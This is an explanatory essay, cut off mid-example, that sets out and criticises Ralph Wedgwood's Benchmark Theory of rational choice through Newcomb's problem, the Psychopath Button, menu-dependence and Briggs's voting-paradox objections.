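# Criticisms of Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory of Rational Choice

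## The theory and the two cases it was built to handle

Benchmark theory (BT) is a rule for rational choice under uncertainty. Ralph Wedgwood proposed it in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, which *Synthese* published online in 2011 and in print in 2013. The name comes from Briggs, whose *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) discussed the theory before Wedgwood's article appeared. An agent who follows BT compares each option with the others open to her in the same circumstances, and she gives most weight to the circumstances she would probably be in if she chose that option.

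Wedgwood offered Benchmark Theory (BT) as a rival to the established evidential and causal decision theories (EDT and CDT). In his view, each gives the wrong answer to a different well-known puzzle. Most objections to BT concern other cases, but they rely on the same calculation that produces its answers to these two puzzles.

### Two kinds of expected value

Decision theorists usually describe a choice by listing the options and the ways the world might be, then assigning a number, called a payoff, to each combination. Wedgwood calls a way the world might be a *state of nature* if the agent is certain that she cannot affect it by her choice. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, rain is a state of nature but getting wet is not. Exactly one of the listed states must hold.

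An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. EDT and CDT differ over which probability to use. The unconditional probability P(S) is the agent's confidence in state S. The conditional probability P(S|A) is her confidence in S assuming she chooses option A. The two can differ even when A has no influence on S, because choosing A can still be evidence about S. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

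Write U(A,S) for the payoff of A in S. The two theories then rank options by these sums, taken over all the states:

EDT(A) = Σ P(S|A) × U(A,S)

CDT(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A,S)

CDT applies one set of weights to every option, while under EDT the weights may change from option to option.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that separates the theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has never, so far as she knows, made a mistake has already guessed what she will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box on a guess of one-boxing and left it empty on a guess of two-boxing. The payoffs, in dollars, are:

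| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose that she values money in proportion to its amount and treats the predictor as infallible. Given that she one-boxes, the million is certainly there, so the EDT value of one-boxing is 1,000,000. Given that she two-boxes, the opaque box is certainly empty, so the EDT value of two-boxing is 1,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing. CDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000p and two-boxing at 1,000,000p + 1,000, where p is her unconditional probability that the million is there. CDT therefore favours two-boxing by 1,000, whatever p is. One-boxing is a *dominated* option, since two-boxing is better in every state.

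Wedgwood sides with CDT here. The money is either in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does can change that, so he thinks it is foolish to leave $1,000 behind. He repeats the philosopher David Lewis's complaint that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. The one-boxer picks the act that would give her good news about her situation, even though the act does nothing to improve it.

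Many people reject two-boxing. Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only one box, and quotes Nozick's observation that people divide almost evenly, with each half thinking the other silly. One-boxers point out that they end up richer, and defenders of CDT answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. Wedgwood does not try to settle this dispute. His theory is for readers who already think two-boxing is right, so a convinced one-boxer can reject BT without needing the later objections.

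### The Psychopath Button

The puzzle that Wedgwood holds against CDT comes from Andy Egan, who drafted *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* in 2005 and published it in 2007. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would far rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan gives no payoffs for this case. Wedgwood supplies some:

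| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Wedgwood also sharpens the evidence. If Paul presses, he is certainly a psychopath, and if he refrains, he certainly isn't.

Let p now be Paul's unconditional probability that he is a psychopath. The CDT value of pressing is −90p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 100p, and the value of refraining is 0, so pressing has the higher value whenever p is below 0.1. Since Paul is a psychopath if and only if he presses, p is also his probability that he will press. CDT therefore has the odd consequence, which Schwarz states in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (2013), that Paul may press only if he is confident that he won't. Egan thinks pressing is clearly irrational, and reports that nearly everyone he has asked agrees. He argues that when you have two options, it is irrational to take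 the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless an unlikely good outcome would be good enough to justify the risk. On EDT, Paul should refrain, because pressing has a value of −90 and refraining has a value of 0.

Schwarz is among those who think CDT handles the case correctly. In later comments on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, he denies that a rational follower of CDT would decide to press. As Paul leans towards pressing, he grows more confident that he is a psychopath, so pressing looks worse, and as he leans away it looks better again. He ends up undecided, and with these payoffs the balance point is p = 0.1. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have also argued that deliberation in such cases can end in a spread of probabilities over the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wedgwood rejects this because he holds that deliberation should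 settle on an option. How strongly the case counts against CDT depends a good deal on that requirement.

Richard Jeffrey, the leading exponent of EDT, had earlier suggested that a rational choice must be *ratifiable*: it must still look best, by expected value, on the assumption that one has chosen it. In Newcomb's problem this gives the answer Wedgwood wants. Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 whichever choice the agent assumes she has made, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. In the button case, neither option is ratifiable. If Paul assumes that he presses, pressing is worth −90 and refraining 0. If he assumes that he refrains, pressing is worth +10 and refraining 0. A strict ratifiability requirement would therefore leave him with no rational choice.

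Wedgwood grants that some situations may be like that. A possible example is Death in Damascus, in which a man must choose between two cities and Death, who is good at predicting his movements, waits in the city where he expects to find him. But in Paul's case, leaving the button alone is obviously sensible. Pressing fails the test by 90 and refraining by only 10, but a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure that difference.

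### Gandalf's principle

Wedgwood's title refers to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that the evil of his day had not come in his lifetime. Gandalf replies that everyone who sees such times wishes the same, but that people have only to decide what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood reads "the time" as the actual state of nature. It is natural to wish for a pleasant state rather than a dreadful one, but he argues that how pleasant the state is makes no difference to the decision. The objectively right choice is the best one available in the actual state, and one can identify it without knowing whether that state is pleasant.

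An agent who does not know which state she is in has to compare her options across several possible states. Wedgwood suggests that she should consider only how much better or worse one option is than another within each state, and ignore how high the payoffs in that state are overall. This restriction is called Gandalf's principle. In Newcomb's problem, it implies that the one-boxer's mistake is to compare the 1,000,000 in one state with the 1,000 in another. Within each state, the options differ only by the extra 1,000 for taking both boxes.

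CDT already obeys the principle. The gap between the CDT values of A and B is Σ P(S) × (U(A,S) − U(B,S)), so adding the same amount to every payoff in a state doesn't change the ranking. Wedgwood compares this with the economist Amartya Sen's point that, with a fixed population, a utilitarian can rank two policies from each person's gain or loss between them, without knowing how well off anyone is to begin with. EDT violates the principle. Subtracting 1,000,000 from both payoffs in the first column of Newcomb's problem changes the EDT values to 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, which reverses the ranking.

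So Gandalf's principle gives no reason to reject CDT. Wedgwood's reason for rejecting it is a separate argument that conditional probabilities should guide choice, which starts from a point about belief. The proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and a person's evidence may strongly support it. But it would be irrational for her to believe it, because it would then be false. Wedgwood concludes that belief in a proposition should be guided by its probability given that one believes it. He thinks choice works the same way. An act might turn out wonderfully for someone who did it without choosing to, but badly for anyone who chose it. So he holds that the choice of an act should depend on how good the act is likely to be given that one chooses it.

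The analogy is weaker than it looks, because believing the sentence about the rain *makes* it false, whereas pressing the button does not make Paul a psychopath. A defender of CDT can accept the example about belief and reply that it concerns a fact within the believer's control, while states of nature are outside the agent's control. Wedgwood considers a related explanation, that belief should be guided by the probability that the proposition *would* be true if one believed it. He answers that degrees of belief set in that way might not obey the laws of probability. That is a problem for the rival account of belief, but not for versions of CDT that use the unconditional probabilities of states. Wedgwood himself claims only that his considerations make conditional probabilities plausible at first sight.

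### The benchmark formula

BT combines the conditional probabilities of EDT with CDT's indifference to overall levels. For each state S it sets a *benchmark*, b(S), a reference value against which to measure every option's payoff in that state. An option's *comparative value* in S is its payoff there minus the benchmark. Its score is the expected comparative value, given that one chooses it:

BT(A) = Σ P(S|A) × (U(A,S) − b(S))

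The rational choice is the option with the highest score. When there are two options, Wedgwood puts the benchmark midway between their payoffs.

In Newcomb's problem, the midpoints are 1,000,500 if the million is there and 500 if it is not. One-boxing falls 500 short of the benchmark in both states and two-boxing exceeds it by 500 in both, so one-boxing scores −500 and two-boxing +500 however reliable the predictor is. More generally, with two options and a midpoint benchmark, an option that is better in every state always has a positive score and the other a negative one.

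For the button, the benchmark is −45 in the state where Paul is a psychopath and +5 in the state where he isn't. In those states, pressing has comparative values of −45 and +5 respectively, and refraining has +45 and −5. Given that Paul presses, he is certainly a psychopath, so pressing scores −45. Given that he refrains, he certainly isn't, so refraining scores −5. Refraining scores higher, so he should refrain.

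With two options, A's comparative value in a state is half the difference between A's payoff and its rival's. BT(A) is therefore half of A's expected advantage over its rival, assuming one has chosen A, and it is negative exactly when A is not ratifiable. Both of Paul's options have negative scores, so Jeffrey's ratifiability test rejects both, whereas BT picks the one whose score is less negative.

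### What the formula subtracts

Multiplying out the brackets splits the score into two parts:

BT(A) = EDT(A) − Σ P(S|A) × b(S)

An option's score is its EDT value minus the benchmark that one should expect given that option.

| Option | EDT value | Expected benchmark | BT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,500 | −500 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 500 | +500 |
| Press | −90 | −45 | −45 |
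| Refrain | 0 | +5 | −5 |

Subtracting the benchmark removes the value an option gets from being evidence of a good state. One-boxing is evidence of being in the rich state, and that state's large benchmark cancels the million. Pressing is evidence of being in the bad state, so the subtraction *adds* 45 to its score and cuts refraining's lead from 90 to 40. If the benchmark were the same in every state, the subtraction would be equal for all options and BT would rank them as EDT does.

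In most everyday choices, the states are probabilistically independent of what the agent does, so P(S|A) = P(S) for every option. The expected benchmark is then the same for all of them, wherever the benchmark is set, and doesn't affect their ranking. BT therefore ranks the options by their EDT value. Under independence this equals their CDT value, so BT agrees with CDT in these cases.

Where the choice is evidence about the state, each option has its own expected benchmark, so changing the benchmark affects their scores unequally. If b(S) falls by d, A's score rises by P(S|A) × d and B's by P(S|B) × d. In Paul's case, lowering the benchmark of the psychopath state raises the score of pressing and leaves the score of refraining unchanged. A drop of more than 40 would put pressing ahead, even though every payoff of both options stayed the same. The benchmark depends on the *menu*, the set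 of available options. If it is the average payoff of everything on the menu, adding a sufficiently bad third option can cause such a drop.

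## Wedgwood's own problem: where to set the benchmark with three or more options

Wedgwood devotes three of the seven sections in his pre-publication draft to the menu problem. The draft already contains the average benchmark and the two rules for leaving options out that Schwarz describes when discussing the published version in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*.

With two options, the midpoint of their payoffs is also the average, so the natural way to set the benchmark for three or more is to average the payoffs of all available options in each state. Wedgwood objects that this average would include options that are physically open to the agent but that she would never consider. Someone choosing between two boxes could also commit a serious crime in a way that guarantees her arrest, or give all her money to the politician she most despises. Wedgwood holds that the mere availability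 of these options shouldn't affect which box it is rational to take, but it does if the benchmark averages over them.

### Left and Right

His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. The agent must take exactly one of two boxes, Left or Right, and a predictor whom she trusts completely has filled them according to a guess about her choice. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | Predictor guessed Left | Predictor guessed Right |
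|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 100 | 1,000 |
| Take Right | 120 | 500 |

The midpoint benchmarks are 110 and 750. If she takes Left, the predictor certainly guessed Left, so Left scores 100 − 110 = −10. If she takes Right, the predictor certainly guessed Right, so Right scores 500 − 750 = −250. BT therefore recommends Left. EDT recommends Right, which it values at 500, compared with 100 for Left.

Wedgwood thinks BT gets this right. The agent who takes Left gets only $20 less than the better box holds, while the agent who takes Right gets $500 less, and he regards taking Right as another case of managing the news. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed with him. Their disagreement makes the case poor evidence for BT, but the menu problem doesn't depend on who is right, because whichever box is the rational choice should remain so when the agent remembers that she could also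 burn her house down.

Wedgwood adds "numerous utterly insane options" to the menu. He stipulates figures that put the benchmark close to −100,000 in both states, rather than calculating the new averages. Left then scores 100,099 and Right 100,500, so BT's recommendation changes to Right.

He attributes the switch to the lower benchmarks, which is not quite the cause. Lowering the benchmark by the same amount in every state raises every option's score by that amount and leaves the ranking alone. The ranking changes because the two benchmarks move closer together. Suppose that the agent has n extra options, each of which pays the same whatever the predictor guessed. Left and Right together pay 220 in one state and 1,500 in the other, and the extra options add equal sums to both totals. With n + 2 options on the menu, the benchmarks differ by 1,280/(n + 2). An option's BT score is its EDT value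 minus its expected benchmark, so:

BT(Left) − BT(Right) = (100 − 500) + 1,280/(n + 2)

| Extra options | Difference between the benchmarks | Left's lead over Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | +240 |
| 1 | 427 | +27 |
| 2 | 320 | −80 |
| 10 | 107 | −293 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −399 |

Adding two options is enough to reverse the verdict. How bad they are doesn't matter, because their payoffs cancel out of the formula. As more are added, the benchmark becomes nearly the same in every state, so BT increasingly ranks the options as EDT does. Left's deficit approaches 400, the same as under EDT. On a realistic menu of options, using the simple average as the benchmark could turn BT into something close to the theory Wedgwood wanted to replace.

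### The best, the worst or the average

Wedgwood compares an average with two other possible benchmarks, the payoff of the best option in each state and the payoff of the worst.

If the benchmark is the best payoff, an option's comparative value is zero or negative, and it measures how far the option falls short of what the agent could have had. This shortfall is *regret*, a notion Wedgwood takes from the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who published their regret theory in 1982. An agent with this benchmark minimises expected regret. If the benchmark is the worst payoff, comparative values are zero or positive, and the agent maximises what Wedgwood calls *relief*.

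The midpoint rule also draws on Loomes and Sugden. Wedgwood notes that for two options his comparative value is in effect their measure of regret and rejoicing, the difference between what one gets and what the other option would have given. But Loomes and Sugden wanted to explain how people actually choose between gambles. Their theory gives large differences more than proportionate weight, and its probabilities don't depend on the choice. BT weights differences in proportion to their size, and it departs from CDT only because its probabilities are conditional on the option chosen.

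Wedgwood objects that both extremes produce ties between options that are plainly unequal. In the Psychopath Button case, for example, both options score 0 under relief, because whichever one Paul takes, he is certain it is the worse one, by 90 if he presses and by 10 if he refrains.

Against regret, he describes the reverse situation. Given either choice, the agent is certain that she has chosen the better option, but by a small margin in one case and a large margin in the other. These payoffs fit the description, if taking A makes state 1 certain and taking B makes state 2 certain:

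| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 100 |

Both options have zero expected regret. With midpoint benchmarks, A scores +5 and B scores +45. Wedgwood says there is an intuitively obvious reason to favour B, but it doesn't seem obvious here, where the agent expects 100 whichever option she takes. By his own account, the objectively right choice is the best one available in the actual state, and she can be certain of making that choice either way. The tie under regret therefore looks like a much smaller problem than the tie under relief.

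Even if both of Wedgwood's arguments succeed, they don't establish the midpoint. Suppose the benchmark for two options lies a fraction w of the way from the worse payoff to the better one. Then w = 0 gives relief, w = 1 gives regret and w = ½ gives the midpoint. In the button case, pressing scores −90w and refraining −10w, so refraining ranks higher for every w above 0. In the case just described, A scores 10(1 − w) and B scores 90(1 − w), so B ranks higher for every w below 1. The arguments therefore exclude only the end points. Wedgwood calls the midpoint the "neutral" setting and says that it seems natural to start there. This is a modest reason for choosing it, given that the value of w can affect the ranking when the probabilities are less extreme.

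The choice matters a good deal for the problem of dreadful options. Here are the scores for Left and Right, first alone and then with two further options that lose $10,000 in either state:

| Benchmark | Left, alone | Right, alone | Left, longer menu | Right, longer menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best payoff (regret) | −20 | −500 | −20 | −500 |
| Average payoff | −10 | −250 | 5,045 | 5,125 |
| Worst payoff (relief) | 0 | 0 | 10,100 | 10,500 |

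Regret sets the benchmark at the best payoff in each state, so dreadful options that are never the best do not affect it. Relief, which uses the worst payoff, is more vulnerable than the average, because a single option that is equally terrible in every state makes the benchmark constant. Wedgwood objects to regret, so he cannot use the simplest solution to his own problem and has to keep the average and exclude some options from it.

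### Shortening the menu

Wedgwood proposes two rules for deciding which options to leave out before taking the average. One excludes any option the agent is virtually certain she will never choose, since there is no point in seriously considering it. The other excludes every dominated option, including weakly dominated ones. He credits Briggs and the philosopher Brian Hedden with showing him that he needed the second rule. In the Left and Right case, either rule would be enough, provided the agent has no inclination towards ruin. An option that loses $10,000 in both states is dominated because it is worse in each state than either box.

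The rule about certainty makes the rational choice depend on how confident the agent is that she will choose sensibly. Suppose one option is dreadful except in one remote state, where it is the best, so that no other option dominates it. An agent who is certain she will never take it can leave it out when setting the benchmark. An agent with the same payoffs who is slightly less confident has to include it, and so may get different advice about the remaining options. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* points out that one can stipulate that the agent is not certain she will avoid the bad option. Wedgwood could not reply that agents are always certain they will avoid irrational options, because applying the rule would then require knowing which options are irrational before the calculation began, making the rest of the theory redundant.

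Wedgwood anticipates the complaint that excluding dominated options is ad hoc. He answers that, as long as no probability is zero, a dominated option loses any pairwise comparison with the option that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies. Schwarz objects that a theory ought to derive the irrationality of dominated options from its principles, since EDT recommends a dominated option in Newcomb's problem and a significant number of philosophers accept that. The rule also removes one-boxing from Newcomb's problem at the outset, which leaves the agent with one option and nothing to compare it with. Wedgwood ignores the rule when he works through that case. Briggs also raised a difficulty about options that only just escape domination.

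Wedgwood also sketches a more complicated procedure. After the same exclusions, the agent considers a range of benchmarks. The average payoff of any subset of the remaining options is an admissible benchmark. She then excludes any option that does not achieve the highest score on at least one admissible benchmark. She repeats the process with the remaining options until she can exclude no more, and any option left is rational to choose.

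As worded in the draft, this procedure is far too permissive. A subset may contain a single option, so the payoffs of pressing the button, −90 and +10, form an admissible benchmark. Measured against itself, pressing scores 0. Refraining scores 0 − 10 = −10, since Paul is certainly not a psychopath if he refrains. Because pressing scores higher on this benchmark, the procedure never eliminates it, and Paul may rationally press. The same thing happens in every two-option case where neither option is ratifiable, the cases that led Wedgwood to reject CDT and ratifiability. Requiring at least two options in each subset would restore his verdict on the button. Wedgwood offers both proposals to make it plausible that the problem has a solution, and says that finding the best version will take much further investigation.

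### The three boxes

Even if some version of these rules removed every option that a sensible person would ignore, adding a reasonable option could still change how BT ranks the others. This conflicts with the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the principle that adding or removing a third option should not change how two others rank. EDT and CDT both satisfy IIA as long as the probabilities stay the same, because each scores an option independently of the other options available.

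Wedgwood accepts that BT violates IIA, and he proves it with an example. An agent may pick one of three boxes:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Probability of state 1, given this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 | 0.1 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.1 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.9 |

Consider the boxes two at a time, with midpoint benchmarks. When only A and B are available, the benchmarks are 1,000 and 450. Box A scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = 305, and B scores −305. The other pairs work the same way:

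| Menu | Scores | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A +305, B −305 | A |
| B and C | B −710, C −810 | B |
| A and C | A −405, C +45 | C |

The pair A and C resembles Newcomb's problem. C is never worse than A, but choosing A is evidence for the state in which both pay. The pair B and C resembles the button case, since each box looks worse than the other assuming the agent has chosen it. BT picks the one with the smaller expected loss.

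When all three boxes are on the menu, whichever one BT selects, another beats it in a pair. No benchmark for the three-box menu can avoid this, because the conflict is already present in the three pairwise verdicts. The regret benchmark, the relief benchmark and every benchmark between them give the same winner in each pair. The numbers therefore don't need adjusting, though Wedgwood allows that they might if the benchmark for pairs were not the midpoint.

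Wedgwood doesn't say which box an agent should take from the full menu, and the answer depends on his exclusion rule. If each state's benchmark is the average payoff of all three boxes, the benchmarks are about 667 and 900. Box A then scores highest, at about −67, compared with −510 for C and about −677 for B. But C weakly dominates A, because they pay the same in state 1 and C pays twice as much in state 2. Wedgwood's rule therefore removes A before the calculation. Of the remaining two boxes, B scores higher, at −710 compared with −810 for C.

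This is awkward for his defence of the rule. He justified excluding dominated options by noting that they lose their pairwise comparisons. A does lose to C, but it has by far the highest score on the full menu, so the rule overrides BT's own calculation.

The resulting pattern of choice is also peculiar. An agent offered A and B should take A. If she is then offered C as well, which is at least as good as A in both states, she should switch to B. Adding C excludes A, but she shouldn't choose C either, because choosing it is evidence for state 1, in which B would have paid $2,000. If Box A held a single dollar in state 1, C would no longer dominate A, and A would rank first on the full menu, about 610 points ahead of B, even though state 1 has a probability of only 0.1 given A.

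### The defence of menu-dependence

Wedgwood claims that violating IIA "casts no doubt whatsoever" on his approach. A menu of A and B is a different situation from a menu of A, B and C, and nobody can be in both at once. An agent needs a ranking to guide her in the situation she is in. Since BT is about how the available options compare with one another, he thinks it unsurprising that a different set of options can produce a different ranking.

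In support, he cites Amartya Sen, who argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that one cannot tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The pattern in the three-box case also appears in everyday choices. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, but asks for brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. The switch looks irrational until one knows more about the diner. Sen gives examples in which such background explains the switch. A modest person who never takes the largest slice of cake, for instance, will refuse a slice when it is the largest on the plate and accept it when someone adds a larger one.

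Sen's argument shows that violating IIA is not in itself a contradiction, but it is less helpful with the three boxes. The modest guest has a recognisable reason, and one can restore IIA by describing the outcomes more fully, since taking the largest slice differs from taking the same slice when a larger one remains. Nothing similar applies to the boxes, because the example fixes how good each outcome is, and adding C does not change those values. If Sen is right that one must look to the agent's objectives, Wedgwood still has to name an objective that makes the switch from A to B sensible.

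Gandalf's principle alone doesn't account for BT's menu-dependence, since CDT obeys the principle and still satisfies IIA. BT is menu-dependent because it combines comparative values with probabilities that vary from option to option. The defence therefore depends as much on Wedgwood's argument for conditional probabilities as on the idea that choice is comparative.

Finally, Wedgwood argues that BT respects a different principle, which is easily confused with IIA. He holds that an agent who temporarily considers only some options from a long menu should rank them as she would in a complete comparison. BT can satisfy this requirement because the full menu fixes the benchmarks, regardless of which options she is considering. For example, with all three boxes available and no exclusions, C outranks B by −510 to −677 whether or not she is thinking about A, and B outranks C only when A is actually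 unavailable.

The exclusion rule complicates this. Once it has removed A from the three-box menu, the benchmarks are those for B and C, namely 1,000 and 900. Measured against them, A would score −100, well above B's −710. An agent who considers only A and B, using the correct benchmarks, will therefore rank A first unless she also remembers that A is excluded because of C. BT satisfies the principle only if the exclusions carry over along with the benchmarks. That position is coherent, but it requires her to survey the whole menu before she can rank any two options on it.

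In his replies, Wedgwood argues against IIA as a general requirement, but a critic can give up that requirement and still object to particular reversals. Wedgwood himself does this when he says that insane options should make no difference. He allows sane options to make a difference, so it matters a great deal whether they do so for good reasons. We can test this in the Left and Right case by adding an envelope that holds $300 whatever the predictor guessed, and assuming that choosing it would leave the agent evenly divided between the two states. No option on this menu dominates another. With average benchmarks, Left scores about −73, the envelope −87 and Right −100, so she should take Left. If we then add a second envelope identical to the first, Left scores −105, each envelope −65 and Right −25, so she should take Right.

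Neither exclusion rule removes the second envelope if she is not certain that she would pass it over. Yet the second envelope gives her nothing she couldn't already have had, and in each state it compares with Left and Right exactly as the first does. Treating identical options as one would not solve the problem, because moving a dollar of the second envelope's contents from one state to the other would make the two envelopes differ. The average benchmark depends on the number of options as well as their value, and nothing in Gandalf's principle explains why the number should matter.

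## Briggs and Ahmed, 2010 to 2012: voting paradoxes and circular preferences

A candidate with no chance of winning an election can still change who wins, and the second envelope similarly changes which option BT recommends. Briggs made this comparison exact in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, which treats decision rules as voting rules. Briggs holds that BT, EDT and CDT all have counterexamples because no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can.

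### Future selves as voters

In Briggs's elections, the candidates are the agent's options, and the voters are her possible future selves, one for each option she might choose. These selves care about the same outcomes but may disagree about which state is actual, because each has a different choice as evidence.

Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, gives a convenient notation for this. Write V_X(Y) for the expected value of option Y according to the self who has chosen X:

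V_X(Y) = Σ P(S|X) × U(Y,S)

In the Psychopath Button case, these ratings are the values that made both options fail Jeffrey's ratifiability test, so each self votes for the option the other chose. In Newcomb's problem, both selves vote for two-boxing.

The three theories count these votes differently:

EDT(A) = V_A(A)

CDT(A) = Σ P(X) × V_X(A), taken over all the options X

BT(A) = V_A(A) − the average of V_A(X) over all the options X

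Under EDT, each self votes only on the option she chose. Under CDT, every self votes on every option, and each vote is weighted by the probability that the agent will become that self. BT, with the average payoff as its benchmark, measures how far each self rates her own choice above or below the average option.

### Two conditions that no rule can meet

In Podgorski's restatement, Briggs shows that no rule for scoring options can satisfy both of these conditions:

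- *Pareto*: if every possible future self rates A at least as highly as B, and at least one rates it higher, then A must rank above B.
- *Self-sovereignty*: whether A ranks above B depends only on the ratings given by the self who has chosen A and the self who has chosen B. If these two rate all the options the same way in two decision problems, A must rank above B in both problems or in neither.

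The idea behind self-sovereignty is that the opinions of a self the agent would become only by choosing C should not affect how A and B are ranked against each other. The condition is weaker than IIA because it lets that ranking depend on what the selves she would become by choosing A or B think of C.

A small example shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose that an infallible predictor has arranged these payoffs:

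| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Choose C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Because the predictor is infallible, each column also lists the ratings of the self who made that choice. The selves who chose A and B both prefer A to B, while the self who chose C prefers B to A. If we change only the last column, so that the self who chose C also prefers A to B, Pareto requires A to rank above B. The selves who chose A and B have the same ratings in both problems, so by self-sovereignty A must also rank above B in the original. The same reasoning puts B above C and C above A, but no set of scores can produce this circular ranking.

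This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Asking voters how strongly they prefer one candidate to another, which often avoids such results, doesn't help here because both conditions already allow a rule to use the full numerical ratings.

CDT satisfies Pareto, provided the agent gives every option some chance of being chosen, but it violates self-sovereignty. In the example, it ranks A above B only if the agent thinks she is less than one-third likely to choose C. EDT satisfies self-sovereignty but violates Pareto, most famously in Newcomb's problem. BT, with the plain average, also satisfies self-sovereignty. It satisfies Pareto when there are two options but can violate Pareto when there are three. In the altered problem, for instance, BT ties A with B although all three selves prefer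 A.

Briggs doesn't think such conflicts arise often. According to the "tickle defence", an agent who notices her own inclinations already has the evidence that her choice would otherwise provide. Her possible future selves then agree about the states and about how good each option is, so EDT, CDT and BT give the same ranking. Wedgwood doubts that this defence explains away Egan's cases, and the argument for BT depends on his being right. If Paul could already tell from his inclinations whether he was a psychopath, pressing the button would give him no further evidence, and the case would no longer count against CDT.

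### Walking away from Newcomb's boxes

BT can violate Pareto even in a version of Newcomb's problem, the case that Wedgwood most wanted to get right, if the agent has a third option of walking away with nothing. The average payoffs are 667,000 if the million is in the box and about 333 if it is not. One-boxing scores 1,000,000 − 667,000 = 333,000. Two-boxing scores 1,000 − 333, or about 667. Walking away has a negative score, whatever it indicates about the prediction. BT therefore recommends one-boxing, although every future self thinks that two-boxing is better by 1,000.

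EDT makes the same recommendation. Briggs also holds that in some cases EDT and CDT both seem right and BT seems wrong. Podgorski's "Reunion in Babylon" is a clear example. It extends Death in Damascus, and Podgorski traces its structure to a three-option case that Egan discussed and credited to Anil Gupta. The agent may stay in Aleppo, where dying would be less unpleasant because his family lives there, or go to Damascus or Babylon. Death's relatives are gathering in Babylon. They will hand the agent over to Death if the agent goes there, and if Death goes there, one of them will find the agent wherever he is.

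| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Death's predictions are almost certain to be correct. EDT recommends Aleppo, and CDT never ranks Babylon above the other cities. With the average benchmark, Aleppo scores about −266, Damascus −366 and Babylon 0, so BT recommends Babylon. Aleppo and Damascus score poorly because an agent who goes to either would have escaped death by choosing differently. Babylon scores better because an agent who goes there would have died in any of the cities.

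### Should each option argue for itself?

Wedgwood replied to an unpublished paper in which Briggs had used the voting analogy against him. He accepts that something like the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, applies to his approach. But he says that the Pareto condition has no rationale here, because all that matters is how strongly each option "votes for" itself. He models his approach on a deliberation, in which the winners are those who argue most persuasively for themselves, rather than on an election.

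This describes BT's formula accurately, since A's score depends only on the ratings of the self who has chosen A, but it describes EDT just as well. To explain why EDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem, Wedgwood has to add Gandalf's principle, that only comparisons within a state should count. But once walking away is possible, comparisons within a state can also favour one-boxing. An agent who has taken one box can say that she did far better than the average option, but she must also admit that taking both boxes would have been better still, and every other future self agrees. It is hard to see why beating the average should matter more than this.

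Podgorski proves that a rule that uses only the ratings V_X(Y) and satisfies IIA must compare A and B by V_A(A) and V_B(B) alone. EDT is the only reasonable rule of that kind, so anyone who wants to use conditional probabilities in this way and still take both boxes has to give up IIA. This supports Wedgwood's rejection of IIA but gives him no reason to reject Pareto.

Wedgwood's own exclusion of dominated options also makes that rejection awkward. If B is better than A in every state, every future self will rate B higher, whatever she believes about the states. Strict dominance is therefore a special case of the unanimity that he says is irrelevant. His rule solves both cases above, because two-boxing dominates its two rivals and Babylon is never better than the other cities. But he still needs to explain why unanimity matters when it results from dominance and not otherwise.

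### A state with negligible probability

Future selves can all prefer one option to another without the first dominating the second, if the second does better only in a state that none of them takes seriously. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* reports that Briggs uses this difference between unanimity and dominance against Wedgwood. Suppose a third option is the best in some state of negligible probability. It is then no longer dominated, so Wedgwood's rule doesn't exclude it, but it still seems that it shouldn't affect how the other two rank.

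One can make this change to Newcomb's problem by adding a remote state with a probability of one in a billion, whatever the agent does:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty | Remote state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 2 |

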